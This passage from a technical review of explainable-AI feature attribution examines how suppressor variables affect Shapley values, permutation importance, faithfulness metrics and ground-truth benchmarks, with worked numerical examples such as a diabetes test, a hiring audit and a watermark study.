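- With only x₂ known, the average of x₁ is 1.012, and the value is 0.703 × 1.012 − 0.711 = 0.
- With both known, the value is the actual output, −0.008.

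Adding x₂ before x₁ doesn't change the value, but adding it after x₁ lowers the value from 0.63 to −0.01. Averaging these changes over both orders gives x₂ an attribution of −0.32. The attribution for x₁ is the average of 0.63 and −0.01, which is 0.31. The suppressor's attribution therefore comes only from the order in which x₁ is already known, because holding the collider x₁ fixed makes x₂ informative about z.

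This version also credits the suppressor in a case where the marginal version does not. When x₁ is 3 and x₂ is at its average of 0, the marginal version gives x₂ an attribution of zero. But an x₁ of 3 suggests a lot of noise, so we would expect x₂ to be about 1.3. Observing 0 instead raises the output, so this version gives x₂ an attribution of 0.45.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that the same thing happens when no particular model is involved. Their value function is the expected target itself, E[Y | S], which is what an ideal model would predict if someone trained it on the features in S alone. In their example a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on some random variation U:

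G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and U has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes and no association with it.

A patient has a glucose reading of 135 and ate 90 units of carbohydrates at breakfast. The reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 37%, and learning about the breakfast then lowers it to 2%, because the food explains the reading. Learning about the breakfast first leaves the probability at 15%. The Shapley value of carbohydrate intake averages its effect over the two orders, which gives −18 percentage points. A reader could take this to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

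Martin and Haufe also simulate patients who skipped breakfast, using glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body-mass index as the features. Taken alone, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but the index's Shapley values are negative when it is high. Because the index is associated with diabetes, the statistical association property allows it any attribution, including one with the wrong sign.

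### Methods that measure lost accuracy

Permutation importance with squared error starts from the error on the intact data. Writing out the average of (y − f(x))² gives five terms:

1 − 2w₁ + 1.8w₁² + 0.5w₂² + 2 × 0.506 × w₁w₂ = 0.231

Here 1.8 and 0.5 are the variances of the two features, and 0.506 is their covariance. Shuffling x₂ removes its correlation with x₁, so the last term, which was −0.506, disappears and the error rises by 0.51. Shuffling x₁ also removes the term −2w₁, because the shuffled x₁ no longer carries information about the target, and the error rises by 1.91. Model reliance, the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before, is 3.2 for the suppressor and 9.3 for the informative feature.

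The increases depend on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary for a classifier that uses only the sign of f, but the loss of accuracy does not depend on that scale. Shuffling x₁ reduces accuracy from 97% to 50%, and shuffling x₂ reduces it to 81%. A classifier trained without x₂ does better, at 87%, because the model with shuffled x₂ subtracts another case's noise, which adds to the disturbance it was trained to remove.

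Another method sets a feature to zero instead of shuffling it. Wilming and colleagues use this as a simple form of pixel flipping, a test that deletes parts of an image in order of their attributions. Setting x₁ to zero raises the error by 1.02 and lowers accuracy to 50%. For x₂, the error rises by 0.25 and accuracy falls to 87%.

Another method trains a new model on each set of features and divides the explained variance, R², by Shapley's formula. With x₁ alone, R² is 1/1.8, or 0.556. With x₂ alone, it is zero. With both, the noise remaining in x₁ has a variance of 0.288, so R² is 1/1.288, or 0.776. The share of x₂ is half of 0.776 − 0.556, which is 0.11, and x₁ gets the other 0.67. Wilming and colleagues report a negative share for the suppressor, but the share cannot be negative under this method, because adding a feature cannot reduce the R² of a refitted regression. Their formula multiplies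 weights by correlations, which gives R² only if the weights come from a least-squares regression on standardised features, and they use the classifier's weights.

Martin and Haufe also consider a version without refitting, which keeps the full model's weights and values a set of features at the sum of wⱼrⱼ over that set, where rⱼ is the feature's correlation with the target. With standardised regression weights, x₁ gets all of the 0.78 and the suppressor gets zero because its correlation is zero. They caution that this result holds only for this example and this approximation of Shapley values. A feature that is associated with the target can also get a negative share. If x₂ contains signal at the strength of 0.3 considered earlier, its weight is still negative but its correlation is positive, so its share of the explained variance is −0.19.

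### Measures that give the suppressor zero

Two other measures in Wilming and colleagues' analysis assign zero to x₂. An M-plot, or marginal plot, shows the model's average output among cases that share a value of one feature, E[f(x) | xⱼ]. Its values at this input, 0.63 for x₁ = 1 and 0 for x₂ = 1, already appeared in the calculation of conditional Shapley values. The M-plot for x₂ is also zero at every other value of x₂. A higher x₂ lowers the output directly, but it also tends to come with a higher x₁, which raises the output, and in the optimal rule the two effects cancel.

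The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of a feature's M-plot curve. The curve for x₂ is flat, so its FIRM is zero, and the FIRM for x₁ is 0.68.

The rows of the table are in different units, so only numbers within the same row are comparable. Local methods are evaluated at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

| Method | Informative feature x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
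| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, marginal expectations | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME, without a penalty | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Change to reach the nearest counterfactual | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| Shapley values, conditional expectations | 0.31 | −0.32 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Setting the feature to zero, squared error | 1.02 | 0.25 |
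| Shapley shares of R², refitted models | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Shapley shares of R², weights of the full model | 0.78 | 0 |
| M-plot | 0.63 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of the data's statistics, including the correlation between features. This is only part of the reason, since Shapley values with conditional expectations use the same correlation and still credit the suppressor. The M-plot and FIRM also evaluate one feature at a time, so they don't measure what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, which is the only way a suppressor improves prediction.

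The zeros also depend on the model being optimal. Suppose a model ignores the suppressor, so that f(x) = x₁. Cases with a high x₂ tend to have a high x₁ and therefore a high output, so the M-plot for x₂ is a rising line that reaches 1.01 at x₂ = 1, and FIRM gives x₂ an importance of 0.72. Both results are nonzero even though x₂ has no association with the target and no effect on the output. A model that subtracts too little of the noise has the same problem to a lesser degree. The M-plot and FIRM therefore do not have the statistical association property for every model.

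Replacing the model's output with the target solves this, because E[Y | xⱼ] − E[Y], which Martin and Haufe discuss as a univariate measure, is zero for any feature independent of the target. But this measure doesn't depend on the model, so a developer cannot use it to find out what a particular model does.

Methods that look at one feature at a time also miss information that only a combination of features provides. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. The two features together determine the target, but knowing only one leaves it equally likely to be −1 or 1. M-plots of a perfect model are flat for both features, and FIRM gives both zero. Martin and Haufe use a product like this to argue that univariate importance is insufficient, although they print the values as 0 and 1, which would make each feature informative on its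 own. The example is also a problem for the statistical association property, which requires zero importance for both features even though the model depends only on them.

### Why faithfulness metrics do not expose the problem

Researchers who propose an attribution method usually have no correct attributions to compare it with, so they compute a faithfulness metric, which measures whether the features with high attributions matter to the model's predictions. Sarpong and Commey list several non-equivalent versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. A third version measures whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output.

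Papers use such scores to judge which method is better. *CID* (2025) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to conclude that its new method is more faithful than the alternatives, including LIME. *Smaller is Better* (2025) uses ROAD (Remove and Debias), which removes features in order of importance and tracks the model's accuracy. The paper interprets a sharper drop as a better explanation.

Removing a suppressor reduces accuracy, whichever method is used. If the replacement for x₂ depends only on x₁ and chance, the prediction can't be more accurate than the best one from x₁ alone, which is 87% accurate, compared with 97% for the full model. Setting x₂ to zero gives exactly 87%, and so does training a new model without it. ROAD replaces the removed feature with a linear prediction from the remaining ones plus random noise, which gives at most 87%. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a method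 that credits the suppressor will look faithful.

A better-known weakness of faithfulness metrics is that a model's score may fall just because the altered inputs are unnatural. ROAD's imputation is meant to reduce this problem, but more realistic replacements do not remove the metrics' blind spot for suppressors. That blind spot appears in a linear model with two features, and Sundararajan and colleagues noted that unnatural inputs are less of a concern for linear models.

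Faithfulness metrics can fail entirely to distinguish a suppressor from a feature that is correlated with the target, as the function x₁ + x₂ shows. Suppose again that the two independent quantities in each case have a standard deviation of 1. When x₂ is a second income, setting it to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and shuffling it raises the error to 2. The increases are exactly the same when x₂ is noise that the model cancels, although only the income is correlated with the target. Wilming and colleagues remark that faithfulness metrics are in effect attribution methods themselves. Such a method would assign x₂ a score of 1 in both cases if it set x₂ to zero, or 2 if it shuffled x₂.

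An attribution method can also score higher on sufficiency by ranking a suppressor above an informative feature, if sufficiency is measured by retraining a model on the top-ranked features. If the Gaussian example has a third feature, x₃, equal to z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, x₃ alone classifies 69% of cases correctly. One attribution method ranks the features x₁, x₂, x₃. Another gives the suppressor, x₂, zero attribution and ranks them x₁, x₃, x₂. A new model trained on the top two features is 97% accurate with the first ranking and 89% accurate with the second.

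Removing the top two features reverses the result. The first ranking leaves x₃, which gives an accuracy of 69%, and the second leaves the suppressor x₂, which gives 50% because it is useless without x₁. The second ranking therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, because accuracy drops further. This makes Haufe and colleagues' conclusion too general if it means that every metric gives a method a higher score for crediting suppressors. All these removal tests score a feature by its usefulness to prediction, which depends on the other features still available, and they do not distinguish features that carry information about the target from features that remove noise from other features.

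The third version on Sarpong and Commey's list, which checks the sum of the attributions, is harder to pass for methods that give suppressors zero attribution. At the input (1, 1), the attributions must add up to −0.008. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and both kinds of SHAP pass because their formulas guarantee the correct sum. The M-plot fails because its two values add up to 0.63. A method that gave x₂ zero could pass only by giving x₁ an attribution of −0.008, although x₁ = 1 is by itself strong evidence for the class z = 1.

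A drop in accuracy in a deletion test also does not show how a model would perform if the suppressor were really absent. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark that acts only as a suppressor, and points out that a model trained to remove it need not do worse on data without it. In the Gaussian example, deleting x₂ from the records lowers accuracy to 87% because the noise is still in x₁. If the source of the noise disappeared, both features would lose it, x₁ would equal z, and the same model would classify every case correctly.

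## Whether giving credit to a suppressor is a mistake

Both sides agree that an optimal model's output changes when a suppressor changes, and that most attribution methods give the suppressor credit for this. They disagree over whether a suppressor counts as important when it has no marginal association with the target.

### The case for requiring a marginal association

Wilming and colleagues illustrate the need for their requirement with a model that predicts a neurological disease from brain data. If an attribution method highlights a brain region, readers will typically assume that the region correlates with the disease or even drives it, but a suppressor region does neither. The researchers do not claim that a marginal association is enough to make a feature important, and some purposes can require further conditions.

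Haufe and colleagues defend the requirement by considering what people use attributions for. One use is checking a model against expert knowledge. A physician who sees a high attribution on a feature she knows is unrelated to the disease may reject a sound model or start to doubt what she knows. The relation between the suppressor and the noise is stable, so she will see the feature highlighted repeatedly and may come to believe that it carries information about the disease.

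In scientific discovery, researchers who see a suppressor highlighted will look for a link with the target that does not exist. Highlighting one also misleads someone choosing an intervention, since changing a suppressor does nothing to the target. Haufe and colleagues add that even the search for confounders depends on the requirement that highlighted features be associated with the target. A confounder influences the target, so finding one first requires recognising which features are associated with the target.

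### The case for crediting the suppressor

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) call it a misconception that attribution methods can be wrong. They were answering a different complaint, that models can be built to trick SHAP or LIME into giving almost any attribution. They reply that an explanation has to be simpler than the model and so leaves things out, and that the methods "describe the formal aspects they describe". The same answer works for suppressors. A gradient of −0.71 on x₂ correctly describes how the output changes with x₂, and the mistake is to read it as a statement about the target. Freiesleben and König trace much of the field's confusion to people not saying whether they want to explain the model's prediction or the target itself.

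This defence is limited, because Freiesleben and König also insist that every method should serve at least one practical purpose, and that its inventors should say how to interpret high, zero and negative values. Someone who offers a method for checking diagnoses can't answer criticism by saying that the method only describes the function. Freiesleben and König agree with Haufe and colleagues on that point.

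There is a better defence, because the weight of a suppressor can also be informative about the target. Suppose that the features and the target are jointly normal, and that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The best prediction is then linear, and

y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + e,

where the error e is independent of all the features. Now take only cases that agree on every feature except xⱼ. Among these cases just wⱼxⱼ and e vary, so the covariance of xⱼ with y is wⱼ times whatever variance xⱼ has left. Dividing by that variance gives

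wⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, y | other features) / Var(xⱼ | other features).

The denominator is positive because the other features do not determine xⱼ, so the weight is zero exactly when the conditional covariance is zero. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so a feature has a non-zero optimal weight if and only if it is conditionally associated with the target.

The numbers for Horst's pilots fit this formula. Among candidates with equal technical scores, verbal ability has a covariance of −0.2 with navigational skill and a variance of 0.75. The ratio of these is the weight, −0.27. The classification example needs a slightly different argument because its target takes only two values. The log-odds of z = 1 are 6.9x₁ − 7.0x₂, so the odds still depend on x₂ when x₁ is known, and learning x₂ helps predict the target.

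The equivalence holds for optimal weights but can fail in real models. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a linear model on data with two nearly identical features unrelated to the target. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts almost cancel on real cases, but shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. Neither feature has a marginal or conditional association with the target, so the scores are correct only as descriptions of the fitted function.

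Outside the linear normal case, an optimal model can also leave out a feature that is associated with the target given the other features. If x₁ affects only how widely the target scatters around x₂, the best prediction under squared error is x₂ alone.

### Exclusive-or

The marginal criterion works poorly for features that are informative only in combination. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Apart from the labels, this is the product of two features from the previous section. The two bits together determine y, but each alone is useless for predicting it, so the statistical association property requires zero importance for both.

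That result is a problem for the argument from scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues describe the hope that attributions will reveal diseases that depend on complex interactions of unknown genetic factors, which classical statistics may miss. If two genes combine by exclusive-or, and each variant is as common as its alternative, neither gene has a marginal association with the disease. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both genes an attribution of zero. Marginal association is therefore not necessary for every discovery.

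Such exact balance is rare, and exact independence from the target is just as rare among real suppressors. If x₂ is 1 in 60% of cases, then y is 1 in 60% of the cases with x₁ = 0 and in 40% of those with x₁ = 1, so x₁ passes the test. A supporter of the criterion could cite this in its defence, but a suppressor with a tiny association passes too, and the criterion then allows it an attribution of any size. Loosening the criterion to require only that a feature add information about the target to some set of other features does not help either, because both bits meet that requirement and so does every suppressor that improves prediction.

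What does separate the two cases is the reason why the features predict better together. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, measure the predictive power of a set of features by how much of the target's variance the best prediction from that set explains. They then take the power of two features together, subtract the power of each alone, and split the remainder into two parts. To do this they find the best prediction of the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Whatever the full prediction explains beyond this sum is due to interaction. The rest is due to dependence between the features, and equals

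−Var(E[g₁ | x₂]) − Var(E[g₂ | x₁]) − 2Cov(g₁, g₂).

The two variances measure redundancy, or how well each feature can replace the other, and always lower the joint power. The covariance raises the joint power if the two contributions tend to have opposite signs.

For exclusive-or, the best sum is a constant, so all of the predictive power comes from interaction. For Horst's pilots, if the variables are normal, the best prediction is a sum and there is no interaction. Redundancy lowers the explained variance by 8.9 percentage points and the negative covariance raises it by 14.2, so verbal ability adds a net 5.3 points.

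König and colleagues found both patterns in real data. In a set of 6,496 wines, density and residual sugar looked like the most relevant features for predicting quality, judging by how much predictive power a model lost without them. Sugar's score came from cooperation with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density relate to quality in opposite directions, and the two relations cancel unless the model has both measurements. In data on Californian house prices, longitude and latitude had the highest scores, mostly because of interaction, since both are needed to specify a location.

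### Inputs the model can do without

A developer who wants to simplify a finished model needs to know which inputs never affect its output. This depends only on the function the model computes, not on whether an input is marginally associated with the target. If she is willing to retrain the model, she needs to know whether each feature is associated with the target conditional on the features that remain. In the classification example, she has to keep the suppressor because accuracy falls from 97% to 87% without it.

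Ewald and colleagues worked out which importance measures can detect which association:

| Measure | How it removes the feature | What a non-zero value implies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Shuffles it among all cases | Marginal association, but only if the feature is independent of the others once the target is known |
| Conditional permutation | Redraws it from its distribution given the other features | Conditional association |
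| Leave-one-out | Retrains the model without it | Conditional association, if both models are optimal |
| One feature alone | Compares a model that has only this feature with a constant prediction | Marginal association, if the model is optimal |

A value of zero is harder to interpret. It rules out the association in the last three rows only for models that are optimal under cross-entropy, because minimizing cross-entropy requires accurate probabilities, while minimizing squared error requires only an accurate average.

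The size of a score also matters. In one simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the target is x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ plus a little noise, and x₄ is a slightly noisy copy of x₃. Because x₃ does not determine x₄ exactly, x₄ has a conditional association with the target given the other features, although they state that it has none. Leaving out x₄ triples the best achievable mean squared error, from 0.01 to 0.03. That increase is about a hundredth of the one from leaving out x₅, so it is too small to see on a chart that compares the features.

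Single-feature scores also don't identify a set of inputs that can all be deleted. If two features are exact copies, the model can do without either one but not both. Citric acidity in the wine data is nearly such a case. It is one of the best predictors of quality by itself, but its leave-one-out score is near zero because other features, mainly volatile acidity, carry much the same information.

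### Auditing a protected attribute

Suppose a hiring model predicts job performance from a test score and the applicant's sex, and that an auditor finds a negative weight for women. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model may be exploiting a relation between sex and performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature. An invented model shows how different the two situations are:

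predicted performance = 25 + 0.5 × score − 5 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

At one company, men and women perform equally well, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The test score is performance plus random error, also with a standard deviation of 10, but the test favours women by 10 points. The formula above is then the optimal model. Women average 60 on the test and men 50, but the model predicts an average performance of 50 for both because the weight on sex cancels the test's bias.

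At another company, men and women both average 50 on the test, but past supervisors rated women 5 points lower than men with the same score. The optimal model has the same formula, and it now predicts 50 for the average man and 45 for the average woman.

If the auditor wants to know whether changing only the entry for sex changes the prediction, she can look at the weight, which shows a change of 5 points at both companies. A method that gave sex zero importance at the first company, as the marginal criterion requires, would hide the fact that the model gives different predictions for a man and a woman with equal scores. But if she wants to know whether women as a group receive lower predictions, she has to compare the model's average predictions for men and women, because the weight doesn't measure this.

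The distinction also affects the remedy. If half the applicants are women and the first company retrains its model without sex, its predictions for women average about 4.4 points higher than those for equally capable men. At the second company, the same step closes the gap. Neither the weight nor the marginal association shows whether the second company's women performed worse or their supervisors rated them unfairly, because the model learned from the supervisors' ratings.

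### Advising someone how to change an outcome

Advice based on an explanation can be meant to change the model's output or the target, and people often assume that the same change will do both. If a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and the advice is to earn a higher salary, the applicant expects the higher salary to lead to approval, and the bank expects it to lower the risk of default.

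Martin and Haufe's diabetes example shows how differently a prediction can respond to a false report of what a patient ate and to a real change in what he ate. An ideal model gives a 66% probability of diabetes for a glucose reading of 135 after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrates. If the patient falsely reports 90 units, the probability drops to 2%. If he really eats 30 more units before the test, his reading rises to 147 and the probability stays at 66%. Neither the false report nor the extra food changes whether he has diabetes.

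So unless the advice is to falsify a record, even someone who cares only about the output needs to know both the function and how acting on one feature changes the others. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues that defines the task as finding the smallest set of actions that changes the output, given a causal model of the features. In general this requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which observational data cannot supply.

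Advice about the target needs the feature's causal effect on the target. A marginal association does not establish one. A symptom is associated with its disease, but treating the symptom need not cure the disease. The lack of a visible association does not rule out an effect either, as an example by König and colleagues shows. Students get four exam points for doing their homework and two for attending a review session. Half of them do each, but those who did the homework tend to skip the session, and only a quarter of the students who attend have done it. Students who attend and students who stay away both average 3 points, so attendance alone has no predictive power under squared error. Still, every student would gain two points by going. (Attendance and points are not fully independent, because students who attend get 2 or 6 points and the others get 0 or 4, so attendance would pass the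 formal version of the marginal criterion. A test that looks only at averages or correlations would reject it.)

Advice should leave out some features even though they affect the outcome. Freiesleben and König note that nobody can become younger, so a recommendation should not include age. An explanation should include it, though, when someone wants to contest a decision as age discrimination.

### Discovering causes

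Neuroscientists have long run both kinds of test on the same data. What they call an encoding model tests whether each brain signal varies with the experimental condition, which is a marginal association. A decoding model predicts the condition from all the signals together, and a signal is relevant to it if it has a conditional association. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what the two tests jointly imply. The answer depends on whether the experimenter applies a randomised stimulus before measuring the brain, or measures the brain before the person responds:

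| Marginal association | Conditional association | Signal after a randomised stimulus | Signal before a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Undecided: it may be a cause, or share a hidden cause with the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

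"Direct" here means that no other measured signal lies in between.

Other researchers had treated suppressors, which are in the third row, as confounds that spoil the interpretation of decoding models. Weichwald and colleagues disagree, because a signal that provides context must influence some of the other signals or share a cause with them, and this is useful to know. Earlier work had combined this reasoning with the assumption that the researchers had measured every relevant signal, and concluded that fast gamma oscillations in the brain influence the slower sensorimotor rhythm. A method that gives suppressors zero attribution would have removed the evidence for this influence.

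Weichwald and colleagues also applied both tests to brain recordings from 18 people instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in several higher brain areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, varied with the instruction but added no information about it once the other signals were known. The researchers concluded that the instruction affects these areas only through other brain activity, a conclusion that neither test could have supported alone.

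The table supports Haufe and colleagues on one point, because it never classifies a signal without a marginal association as a cause or an effect. This relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only because of the causal structure, never because influences cancel exactly. The assumption fails when two fair bits cause a response through exclusive-or. Each bit then fails the marginal test but passes the conditional one, so the table classifies both as context, even though flipping either bit would always change the response.

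## What tests on data with known answers have found

A ground-truth benchmark tests attribution methods on data with a known answer. The experimenter designs the process that generates the data, and so decides which features carry information about the target. She then trains a model, applies attribution methods to it, and scores how well the highest attributions match the informative features. The score depends on what she counts as informative. Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers, who built a series of these benchmarks with suppressors in mind, mostly count a feature as informative if it has a marginal association with the target.

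### A signal in 64 pixels

In their paper on linear benchmark data, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels and treated each pixel as a feature. An image x is a weighted sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

The target y is −1 or 1, and the signal pattern a is non-zero in the upper left and lower left of the image. The distractor ρ is a random number unrelated to the target, and its pattern d covers the upper left and upper right. The last part, η, is noise correlated between pixels. The upper-right pixels contain no signal, but they are suppressors because a classifier can use them to remove the distractor from the upper left.

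The researchers varied the weight of the signal, λ₁, from 0 to 0.08 in five steps and made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each step. For each dataset, they trained linear classifiers on 800 images and tested them on the other 200. At the highest weight, accuracy was nearly perfect.

They scored the absolute values of the attributions in two ways. The first score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel with signal gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen pixel without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The second score was the share of pixels above a threshold that contain signal, with the threshold set so that at least 90% of the pixels without signal fall below it. This score mostly ignores informative pixels with low attributions, which is useful because a classifier need not use every informative pixel.

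LIME and two forms of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, even when the classifier made almost no mistakes. Relevance propagation and SHAP did moderately well, although the researchers used a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave more importance to the upper right, which has only the distractor, than to the lower left, which has only the signal. FIRM and the methods based on activation patterns had nearly perfect scores.

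The benchmark's definition of a correct answer partly explains this success. An activation pattern is the covariance of each pixel with the model's output, and the output of a nearly perfect classifier closely follows the target. The benchmark counts a pixel as informative if it varies with the target, so the winning methods calculate almost the same thing as the benchmark's correct answer. The classifier's own weights also gave importance to the upper right, even though they completely describe a linear classifier. A method can therefore score low on this benchmark and still describe the function well.

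In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left. The distractor overlaid all eight remaining informative pixels, and the classifier had to rely more on the upper right. The second score fell considerably for the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. The theory predicts a fall, though some of it probably occurred because there were fewer informative pixels to find.

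### Shapes, lesions and pronouns

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to non-linear problems. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and show T or L shapes, each made of four blocks, on a noisy background. In the linear task, a T in the upper left indicates one class and an L in the lower right indicates the other. In a multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but change the strength of the noise there instead of adding brightness. In a third task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In the last task, an exclusive-or, every image contains both shapes. In one class, both are added to the background or both are subtracted from it, and in the other, one is added and one is subtracted.

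Clark and colleagues count the pixels of the shapes as informative in the exclusive-or task, and they wrongly state that this agrees with the marginal criterion. Each shape is positive in half of the images of each class and negative in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The benchmark therefore rewards methods for crediting features that are informative only together, which the statistical association property does not allow. The benchmark's standard is more sensible for this task.

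The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model. They compared results on backgrounds of independent noise with results on smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels are correlated and background pixels can act as suppressors. The methods usually matched the shapes less well on smoothed backgrounds. The difference was clearest for the moving shapes, as measured by the share of total attribution that fell on the shape.

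Suppressors may not be the only reason for this difference. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the shapes separately for each background so that the models reached at least 80% accuracy. In the task with moving shapes, the shape had a weight of 0.575 on independent noise but 0.375 on smoothed noise, so it was also fainter where the methods did worse. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the suppressor explanation. It reports the same decline on smaller images and shows that removing the correlations between pixels before training can partly reverse it.

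Clark, Wilming and Haufe also scored a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that has no access to the model. On smoothed backgrounds, it beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shape and exclusive-or tasks, probably because most of the sharp edges in those images belong to the shapes. A method can therefore score well on such images by highlighting whatever stands out, whether or not the model uses it.

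The same problem affects a more realistic test in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions with either compact or irregular outlines to each image. A neural network had to tell the two types apart. The researchers started from networks trained on everyday photographs or on brain scans labelled by sex, and retrained anywhere from one block of layers to the whole network. To score an explanation, they took as many of the highest-rated pixels as the lesions contained and calculated the share that lay inside a lesion.

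Nearly all the networks exceeded 90% accuracy, and most attribution maps marked most of the lesions, though rarely all. Scores differed widely between methods. They also depended on the images used for the first round of training and on how many layers the researchers retrained, even after correcting for differences in accuracy. Both classes contain bright lesions, and only the outline separates them, so a method that marks every bright spot would score well without showing how the network distinguishes the classes. *Feature salience* warns that, for this reason, inserted lesions can make attribution methods look better than they are.

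Text is a useful comparison because it has no bright spots. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. The model has to identify the version. Only the altered words are informative, because all the others occur equally often in the three classes. The researchers changed every gendered word in one dataset and only the words that refer to the subject in the other, where "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt".

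The researchers adapted BERT, a language model from 2018, to the task and measured what share of the attribution fell on the altered words. Integrated gradients consistently did best among the methods applied to BERT and beat random attributions. No method scored as high as a simple baseline that ignores the model and uses the covariance of each word with the class. On the dataset with only the subject changed, most methods put less than a quarter of the attribution on the altered words.

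Wilming and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to associations BERT had learned earlier between gender and other words. In support of this, retraining the layer that represents individual words improved the scores. A small network trained only on these sentences also did better.

But some of the attribution to other words may accurately describe the model. In a sentence about a man and his aunt, the model needs the other words to determine which gendered words refer to the subject. Those other words have no association with the class by themselves, but they help the model interpret the words that do. The researchers do not expect any method to score perfectly, and they call agreement with the data only one goal of explanation.

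### A watermark on cats and dogs

In a well-known success for attribution methods, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation in 2019 to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The attributions marked a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and many people concluded that the method can reveal what a model has learned. *Feature salience* (February 2026) tested this conclusion experimentally.

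The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In the class-dependent version, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appears on half of the images in each class. The third version has no watermark. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, then tested every network on unseen images from all three. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a network gives a higher dog score to a random dog image than to a random cat image.

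| Watermark in training | Tested on class-dependent | Tested on balanced | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on class-dependent watermarks used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class. The networks trained on balanced watermarks performed about equally well on all the test sets. With a useful attribution method, a developer should be able to tell which of these two kinds of network she has.

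To test this, the researchers compared the attributions for each test image with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two versions of relevance propagation called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, and deconvolution, which sends a modified gradient back through the network. They then divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a ratio of 1.8 means it gets about 22% of the total absolute attribution.

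The table gives the averages for dog images with the watermark in its usual place. The number in brackets is the average for the same pixels in the same images without the watermark.

| Method | Trained on class-dependent | Trained on balanced | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 (1.04) | 1.21 (1.01) | 1.72 (1.24) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 (1.11) | 1.64 (1.04) | 2.31 (1.20) |
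| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 (1.11) | 1.63 (1.04) | 2.26 (1.19) |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 (1.15) | 1.65 (1.06) | 2.17 (1.21) |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 (1.00) | 1.62 (0.97) | 2.87 (1.15) |
| Laplace filter, no model | 1.58 (1.05) | 1.58 (1.05) | 1.58 (1.05) |

Every method highlights the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for the networks trained on images without watermarks, which cannot have learned that a watermark indicates a dog. The Laplace filter, which uses no network, gives the watermark nearly as much importance as integrated gradients does for the balanced networks.

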